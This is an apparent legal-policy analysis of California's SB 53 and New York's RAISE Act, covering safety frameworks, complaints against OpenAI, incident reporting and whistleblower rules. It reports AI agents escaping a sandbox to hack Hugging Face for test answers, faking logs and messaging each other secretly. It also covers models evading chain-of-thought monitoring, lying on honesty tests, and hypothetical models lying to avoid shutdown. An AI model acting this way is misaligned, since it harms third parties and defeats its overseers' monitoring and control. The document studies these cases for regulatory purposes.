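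Companies were writing vague safety frameworks before the state laws. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the company used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. SB 53 gives companies a new reason to keep their frameworks vague.

Defenders of the laws reply that nobody yet knows what the right rules are. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the center-right American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, said before joining OpenAI that the law's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength.

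*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, builds on the California working group's case for gathering evidence first, so that lawmakers can use what companies disclose to write better rules later. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as something California still has to decide, and it does not regard SB 53 as final.

The defenders are probably right that a legislature should not write technical tests into a statute. OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that it had no definitive way to measure how long a model could operate on its own, and lawmakers in 2025 could hardly have done better. That is a reason to let companies choose their methods, but not to make them the only judges of whether they kept their promises.

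Gallagher points to accounting as a middle way. In the United States, an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for company accounts under a federal regulator's supervision, so companies do not write the rules they are audited against. Gallagher warns that audits alone would achieve little for AI, because a company would easily pass an audit against a framework it designed to be undemanding. OpenAI wrote in a policy essay in September 2026 that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and called for democratically accountable standards and independent verification.

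### How three companies treat loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It is a useful test of these frameworks because it is one of the three kinds of catastrophic risk in SB 53 and one of the hardest to measure. OpenAI divides it into three tiers, which refer to the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers monitor this reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

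| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but falls short of human experts | Deceives in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to do so |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
| 3 | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Hides so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control |

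These descriptions are fairly concrete, but OpenAI does not attach a particular safeguard to each tier. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but does not quantify them. It also calls the tiers exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially.

According to Gallagher, Anthropic's compliance framework has a similar weakness because it also defines tiers without binding the company to specific safeguards. Google makes a more general promise in its Frontier Safety Framework to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". That should catch an update that makes a model much better at acting alone, but Google decides which increases are material.

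In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework containing a measurable promise. It would not deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that carries out tasks on its own.

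SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released that model. Had it been, the release could have led to a penalty, because anyone could compare the score with the limit. OpenAI's more cautious wording would be much harder to enforce.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies' safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that most companies described research they hoped to do.

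### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first launch it was treating as "High capability" in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

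OpenAI had not yet published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, so the complaint relied on the company's Preparedness Framework, its older policy on severe risks. The Midas Project argued that a High rating in cybersecurity triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Those safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had apparently released the model without them. Gallagher notes that OpenAI announced in the system card's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

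OpenAI told Nolan that the watchdog had misread the policy. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said that the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed the model lacked that autonomy, based on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

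Several outside readers rejected the claim of ambiguity. They included Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode; the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz; and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. The California attorney general's office told Nolan only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, and would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Much of this case depends on how a court would read a sentence that OpenAI wrote. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no rule on whether they should treat a safety framework the same way. If courts gave the company the benefit of the doubt, unclear drafting would become a defense. OpenAI also disclosed its interpretation in the system card, which would help it argue that it made any misleading statement in good faith. The Midas Project responds that the company should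 have clarified the rule before the release.

### The missing risk tiers

Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a broader accusation that the Midas Project made in September 2026: that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. By then OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

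In the watchdog's reading, OpenAI had committed to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in every category. But OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-5.6 preview (released in June), GPT-5.6 (July) or GPT-6 Astra (September). Forlini and Nolan found no mention of the tiers in the system cards and no sections matching the four categories. The Midas Project stressed the missing loss-of-control assessment because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

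OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had evaluated the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. OpenAI said the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how those existing practices meet particular legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

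The framework's text gives each side some support. OpenAI does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. It says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it has no tier table for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. Manipulation is also not among the dangers SB 53 counts as catastrophic, so a missing tier there would be the weakest part of the complaint.

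OpenAI's position is harder to defend for the other three categories. It wrote that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk, and documents the results in its transparency reports. SB 53 separately requires it to summarize each catastrophic risk assessment under the framework and the results. If OpenAI assigned a tier for loss of control but left it out of the transparency report, the report may have been incomplete. If it never made the assessment, it may have failed to follow its framework. It could avoid both problems by showing that it assessed the risk in another way and published an adequate summary under a different name.

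OpenAI has some support for that defense. The Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement, which the newer framework lists as one source of loss of control. OpenAI also reported in its safety overview for Astra that models of that class could evade monitoring of their chain of thought "under adversarial conditions", mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. It added that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

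The same finding shows why stating a tier would have been informative. OpenAI's description of tier 2 includes evading chain-of-thought monitoring, but also requires a model to evade detection reliably and across several methods. The safety overview shows that Astra has some of this ability, but not whether OpenAI thinks it has enough to reach the tier. The omission raised in the complaint therefore matters for loss of control. It matters less for cybersecurity, because the public already knew that OpenAI had given Astra its highest rating.

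### What the laws add to voluntary policies and the EU code

Companies were publishing safety frameworks well before any state required them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US developers promised governments that they would maintain and follow their frameworks. Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted that year that companies would discard the frameworks once they became inconvenient.

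The state laws make it harder to discard a framework, since a large frontier developer must always have one and publicly explain each material change. The ban on false statements may also give some legal force to a voluntary policy. For example, if Anthropic falsely claimed to be following its Responsible Scaling Policy, it could be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, even though it had named another document as its legal framework. It would still be free to change the voluntary policy.

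The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for similar documents. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework based mainly on the code's safety chapter. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks despite the political opposition to state AI laws.

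OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California and the EU, but some of its promises apply only under EU rules. For models subject to the AI Act, OpenAI promises to consider every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and to update a report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. SB 53 requires neither. A company that discovers a new danger does not have to revise its published transparency report unless it substantially modifies the model. OpenAI also promises to write a plan to fix any failure to follow the EU code, but makes no equivalent promise for California.

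California's law reaches further in one respect, because it binds every large frontier developer, whether or not the developer has signed anything. But it may require less of OpenAI, which describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the safety framework it keeps for the EU. In California, that summary is the whole framework, so SB 53 probably does not require OpenAI to follow any stricter rule that appears only in the fuller European document.

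## Which incidents must be reported, and the Hugging Face case

Both laws require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but they define the term so narrowly that the best-known AI accident of 2026 may not qualify. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. The agents escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives incident reports under SB 53, took the view that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

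### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces lists four kinds of incident:

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorization, and a person dies or is physically hurt as a result;
2. a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes reality and does harm;
3. people lose control of a frontier model, and this kills or physically injures someone;
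4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and does so outside a test meant to provoke such deception.

The first three require actual harm. For stolen weights and loss of control, one injured person is enough, but property damage does not count. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt.

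The second category counts property damage, but it uses the thresholds in the definition of catastrophic risk, which are 50 casualties and $1 billion. A model that escaped its developer's control and did $900 million of damage to banks without injuring anyone would therefore fall outside the first three categories.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. It excludes deception that a test is designed to provoke. For example, if researchers tell a model that they are about to shut it down, to see whether it lies to prevent this, a lie is not reportable. If the same model altered its monitoring records during ordinary programming work, the incident could be reportable, provided that it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

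New York's amended RAISE Act, as published by the State Legislature, uses the same four categories in nearly identical words. So does Illinois's SB 315, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). An incident that falls outside California's definition will therefore probably fall outside the other two states' definitions as well.

### Deadlines and what the public will see

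The states differ more on timing than on what developers must report.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | The new office in DFS |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| If death or serious physical injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same |
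| Yearly summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

Suppose a developer finds strong evidence of a critical safety incident on 1 June but does not confirm it until 10 June. In New York, its report is due on 4 June. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident only on 10 June, which would give it until 25 June. SB 53 does not specify whether "discovering" an incident means learning of the event or realizing that it meets the legal definition.

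The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, so a police force or public health agency may hear of an incident before Cal OES does. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that in New York this notice does not replace the 72-hour report. California's law has the same structure, which suggests that a developer there must also report to both the emergency authority and Cal OES.

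A report can be very short. The form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers may add information later but do not have to. New York's office can use its rulemaking power to require more information after an incident.

In both states, members of the public can also report incidents. Officials must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

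The public will see little of this material because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Cal OES may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security.

From 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. It must combine and anonymize the information, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If developers reported three incidents in a year, readers might learn the number and roughly what kind they were, but not which companies or models were involved. New York's report will have the same limits, but the office there must also include other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

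### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and what the company, quoted by KQED, called "an even more capable pre-release model".

OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. To see their full abilities, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

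*The Courtesy Regime*, an essay from August 2026, summarizes the timeline that Hugging Face later published. The campaign lasted four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, and the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. They took about 17,600 actions. They read passwords and other secrets but destroyed nothing, and the only customer data they accessed were five data sets connected to the test.

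The first accounts left it unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation that relied on access granted by OpenAI. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the two groups found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

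OpenAI limited that investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in those weeks, but weak evidence of what OpenAI knew and when.

### The three categories that require harm

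The incident does not fit the category on model weights. The agents were looking for test answers, and even if they had copied a frontier model's weights, nobody was injured.

The incident does not fall under the catastrophic risk category because the harm was too small. The agents' behavior closely matches two items on the statutory list, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But nobody died or was seriously injured, and *The Courtesy Regime* estimates the cost at "some number of engineering weeks", far below the $1 billion threshold. A fall in a company's share price would not count toward that threshold in New York, because the RAISE Act does not treat lost equity value as property damage.

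Loss of control is the most natural description of what happened. OpenAI meant to confine the agents, but they spent days on the internet attacking another company. Although SB 53 does not define loss of control, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it was in control throughout. However, the incident injured nobody, so it was not reportable under this category.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

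The deception category is harder to rule out. It has four parts, and an incident must satisfy all of them.

The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible because the agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information. They also saw an innocent explanation, that the agents were using every available means to solve the task. Public accounts at the time did not establish whether the agents had hidden their efforts. The faked logs reported in August make the innocent explanation much less convincing, because a false log misleads anyone who relies on it to monitor the system.

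The second part is that the deception served to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. *The Courtesy Regime* argues that the category does not fit because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the relevant controls. OpenAI had switched off the filters against hacking, but it was still relying on the sandbox to keep the models off the internet, and the agents defeated the sandbox. A better defense would be that the agents escaped by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously deception. The faked logs weaken that defense, because logs are a means of monitoring.

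The third part excludes incidents only if they occur in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than Mission Local's description of SB 53 as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of prepared targets in a closed environment and, as Arnold and Llerena point out, did not appear to have planned for an attack on a real company. It had even less reason to design the test to make agents falsify their logs, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

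The remaining requirement is that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. They write that autonomous hacking ability raises the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but that most improvements in AI models do too. They regard this incident, which had limited cost and caused no injuries, as far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the law is aimed at.

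The incident arguably falls into this category, which requires an increase in risk, not a disaster. The agents showed that they could work together for days against a real company without human direction. If they could also falsify the records that people use to monitor them, a more destructive attack would be harder to notice and stop. On the other hand, they were trying to cheat on a test and avoided causing damage. SB 53 does not specify how large an increase is "material", or whether to measure it against the developer's earlier assessment or against other models.

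The August findings make a duty to report more plausible than it seemed in July, but OpenAI could still defend its position on the final requirement. The deadline is also uncertain. If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident by 21 July, when it publicly identified its models, its report was due by 5 August. If it learned of the falsified logs only later, it could argue that the 15 days began then.

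Arnold and Llerena see a deeper problem with this category. A developer often cannot tell without investigating whether an incident involved deception or points to a greater danger to the public. The law makes those findings a condition of reporting, although reports are meant to produce that kind of information. A company that investigates carefully may therefore have to report an incident that a less curious company might not.

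### The official view

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified at a 10 August hearing of the State Assembly's privacy committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Politico also reported that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Snow testified before METR and Redwood Research published their findings, so his statement does not show how Cal OES would treat the falsified logs. The agency did not publicly change its position when Mission Local contacted it in September. A spokesperson said the law was not meant to make companies report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is correct, but it does not address whether this incident fell under the deception category.

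Arnold and Llerena come closest to a contrary reading, concluding that the answer is "arguably" no but accepting that the incident might meet one or more parts of the test. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, raised a different doubt at the hearing: "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

Cal OES's view carries weight but does not bind the courts, and no court has yet interpreted the definition. The state's attorney general has sued OpenAI over its safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), but a company can have inadequate safeguards without breaking a duty to report. If Cal OES keeps this view, its first yearly report could leave out the most widely discussed AI incident of 2026.

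### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the real systems of three organizations during hacking tests. After OpenAI's announcement, it had searched 141,006 past test runs for such cases, according to *The Courtesy Regime*. The earliest case dated from April. An outside partner had set up the tests wrongly, so the models had internet access even though they had been told they were in an isolated environment.

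In one case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model broke into a system, worked out that it was real and stopped. Two of the three organizations had not noticed anything.

According to *The Courtesy Regime*, Anthropic's July account blamed the company's test software and operations rather than the models' alignment. Anthropic also reported that no model had tried to copy itself out of its environment or deliberately escape it.

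The three categories that require harm don't apply here, for the same reason as in the Hugging Face case. The deception category fits less well than it did there, because the models reached the internet through human error and nothing in the essay's summary suggests that they deceived Anthropic. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents, a similar one at Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

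A short reporting deadline is useful only if developers check their own systems promptly. Even if the April incident had qualified, the deadline would have done little to speed up the report. California's 15 days would have started when Anthropic discovered the incident during its July review, about three months after it happened. New York's 72 hours would probably have started then too, because a company does not obviously "learn" facts in records it has not read.

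### Proposals to close the gap

Senator Wiener blames the gap on Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He told Mission Local he believed that bill would have covered the attack. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

His claim is plausible. SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or in which important controls failed. It did not require injury or deception, but the incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about risk that it can make under SB 53.

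Nathan Calvin of Encode made a different case for SB 1047, arguing that its audits and duties to take precautions could have helped prevent agents from escaping. Newsom's office responded to such criticism by pointing out that he had signed SB 53, which it described as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed. They would also include events that reveal security failures or unexpected abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. Because a basic report takes so little work to write, they think a state can reasonably ask for many more of them and keep narrow definitions for heavier duties. Developers could send a brief notice first and a full account after dealing with the emergency.

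Arnold and Llerena also want reports to contain more detail. A short statement under the current laws need not explain how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether earlier incidents should have warned it. Without those answers, officials cannot easily tell a careless test from a new and dangerous ability. They would let agencies set the required details by regulation and investigate when a report leaves important questions unanswered.

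The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, defines reportable incidents more broadly. Three of its four reporting triggers require no harm, according to the LessWrong forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, and developers would have 72 hours to report.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a year after lobbying against it. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to request changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It proposes to define a serious incident as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

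The attack on Hugging Face clearly fits that wording, and so does at least one of Anthropic's cases, in which a model reached a real database. The definition would also apply before anyone was injured. But OpenAI's wording requires danger to a third party, so it would not cover a model that copied its own weights to a hidden part of its developer's network, or falsified its logs, without affecting another company. Lawmakers would also have to add these incidents to the list that developers must report, because a duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to inform the state.

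Some observers suspect that OpenAI's request would also burden its rivals. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), argued that large companies may be able to absorb the costs of new safeguards while their competitors cannot. OpenAI has said its own improvements took "substantial engineering work" and a meaningful amount of computing power, and delayed its research. The request may also help OpenAI repair its reputation with regulators and investors.

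How much the amendment would burden smaller companies depends on how lawmakers draft it. If the monitoring duty applied only to large frontier developers, a startup with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt, and the burden would fall mainly on companies such as Anthropic, Google and Meta. If it applied to every frontier developer, the suspicion would be more plausible. Monitoring during testing might have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face, so the rule may have merit despite OpenAI's commercial interest in it.

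No amendment closing the gap appears to have passed. OpenAI made its request ten days before California's legislative session ended, which left lawmakers little time to act in 2026. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November, still listed among California's unfinished tasks the need to "ensure that sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government".

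## How a violation would come to light

A developer can break its own safety framework without causing an incident it must report. If it skipped a promised test or left a bad result out of a summary, outsiders would probably not notice, and neither state's law provides for routine inspections. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

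Events in 2026 mostly confirmed this. The Midas Project found the alleged framework violations by comparing OpenAI's published documents. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents. No state agency uncovered any of these cases.

The laws give the states some access to what happens inside a company, through its employees and confidential summaries of its risk assessments. They let the company decide whether to have outside evaluations.

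### Which employees SB 53 protects

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which bars employers from punishing an employee for reporting a suspected violation of law. SB 53 made safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports legal duties, so the older law now protects any employee who reports a breach of those duties.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also defines "covered employees" as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees may report a danger even if the company has broken no law.

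| | Covered employees | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| What they may report | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk | A violation of any law, including SB 53 |
| What they must believe | They have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows the violation or danger | They have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation |
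| Whom they may tell | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Any government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |

Covered employees also keep their rights under the general whistleblower law. Only that law protects them for reporting a violation to Cal OES, because SB 53's own list of recipients does not include the agency. If the danger involves no violation, they are protected only if they report it to the attorney general or a federal authority instead. Neither law's list includes journalists or watchdog groups.

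The law protects an employee who had reasonable cause for a report, even if the report turns out to be wrong. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had told the attorney general in February 2026 that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. The law would protect the engineer even if a court later accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework, as long as the engineer's reading was reasonable. Several outside experts shared the engineer's reading, which would help show that it was reasonable.

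It is less clear who counts as a covered employee. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, explains that the term could include much of a laboratory's staff or only a few members of its safety team. The text partly supports the broad reading. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is broader for whistleblowers than for company reports, and includes theft of model weights that causes only property loss. Information security staff work to prevent such thefts, so they are arguably responsible for addressing that risk and therefore covered.

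### The internal channel and the remedies

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has violated SB 53 or is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

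This internal channel could matter more than the external ones, because a board that has received a warning cannot easily claim ignorance later. But LawAI points out that the standard for using the channel is lower than the standard for protection from retaliation. An employee who sincerely suspects a danger may use the channel without reasonable cause, but SB 53 then gives them no claim for retaliation if the company identifies and fires them.

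Every frontier developer, large or not, must tell covered employees about their rights, through a workplace notice or in writing once a year. It may not use a policy or contract to stop them from making protected reports.

An employee who suffers retaliation for a report can sue, but must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. If a company fires a safety researcher two weeks after a report to the attorney general and blames poor performance, negative performance reviews written after the report would probably not meet that standard.

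A court can issue an injunction while a retaliation case continues, and it must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. An employee who wins can also recover attorney's fees.

The state's own penalty for retaliation is a much weaker deterrent than the threat of a private lawsuit. According to LawAI, the maximum is $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much every 11 minutes.

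SB 53 does not mention departing employees who could lose valuable shares if they speak out. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told a US Senate committee that the company had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it or lose all their equity, the San Francisco Public Press reported. SB 53's ban on contracts that prevent disclosure might apply to such an agreement, but it refers only to a "covered employee", and a court would have to decide whether that includes former employees.

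### Whether late amendments narrowed eligibility

The San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced dozens of lines in SB 53 and sharply restricted its whistleblower protections. The outlet's main criticisms concerned who may report, what they may report and when.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees, though earlier drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. The narrowing is a serious loss because, as LawAI notes, contractors often carry out the industry's red-teaming and safety evaluations. Newsom's expert working group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too.

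The criticism about subject matter is partly right. An employee who reports a danger that violates no law must connect it to a catastrophic risk, which has a high threshold for harm. An employee who expects a criminal to use a model for a cyberattack under close human supervision does not meet this test, however large the expected damage. By contrast, the newspaper found that federal protections in aviation, rail and the car industry cover any safety hazard.

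But the newspaper was wrong to describe SB 53 as protecting most employees only after harm has occurred. It treated the four kinds of critical safety incident as a list of what employees may report, but in the enacted text that list helps determine which employees are covered. Covered employees may report a danger before it causes harm, and they may report any violation of SB 53, such as a missing transparency report, even if it never harms anyone. Other employees may report violations under the general law. When the newspaper asked Senator Wiener whether the protection applied before harm, he said he thought it was "before or after".

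Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires reasonable cause, not proof, but AI risks are new and hard to quantify, and LawAI worries that the high threshold will discourage people from coming forward.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended narrower protection. He said that if too many people qualified, more might use the law unfairly against companies, and that companies had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to restrict what whistleblowers may disclose and to whom, but a weaker reason to exclude contractors, because SB 53 already directs reports to officials and people inside the company and exempts employee reports from public records requests.

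*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still credited SB 53 with recognizing that employees need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights. It is uncertain whether they will use those rights. Preliminary survey results in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* indicated that very few people working at AI companies trusted the government to act on reports quickly and knowledgeably. One person said they were not well informed about their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking.

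If a whistleblower reports a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of law, LawAI finds no clear mandate for California's attorney general to intervene. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of whistleblower reports, which should at least show whether anyone is using the system.

### Whistleblowers in New York

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section and does not require an internal reporting channel. New York instead relies on its general labor law, which is broader than SB 53 in some ways. It protects contractors as well as employees, and LawAI explains that it covers reports of significant danger to even one person. But most of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, and New York's labor law may not help staff who work there.

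New York is also inviting tips before the RAISE Act takes effect. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential online portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a local news report. Workers can submit complaints anonymously, and her office can already act on some of them under other laws, including the state's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security.

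### Summaries of risk from internal use

AI companies often use a model internally before they release it. The public receives no transparency report during that time, because the duty to publish one begins at deployment. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had not yet been released, which shows that a model can be dangerous during this period.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do so every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule in writing. In New York, a developer can change the schedule only if the DFS office agrees. DWT advises companies to consider asking for less frequent summaries, so the office may have to decide such requests early.

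The laws do not specify what a summary must contain. The phrase "any assessment" could also be read to let a company avoid the duty by never assessing its internal models. That would be risky, because the company's framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. If the company committed to such assessments in its framework, failing to make them would itself be a violation.

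If a summary showed that a model used for programming had repeatedly disabled the software that monitors it, Cal OES could ask the developer for the full assessment, but SB 53 gives the agency no express power to demand it, inspect the model or restrict its use. The law requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports, but does not require it to review these summaries.

It is also unclear whether Cal OES could send the summary to the attorney general, who alone can sue. SB 53 expressly allows the agency to pass on incident reports and whistleblower reports, but that permission does not mention summaries of internal risk. The law requires Cal OES to limit access to the summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know". The agency could argue that an enforcement lawyer has such a need, but a developer might reply that the legislature deliberately left summaries out of the permission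 to share.

New York avoids this problem because the New York State Senate's text allows the DFS office to send internal-risk summaries to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. California could then learn from New York about a danger that it had little power to investigate under its own law.

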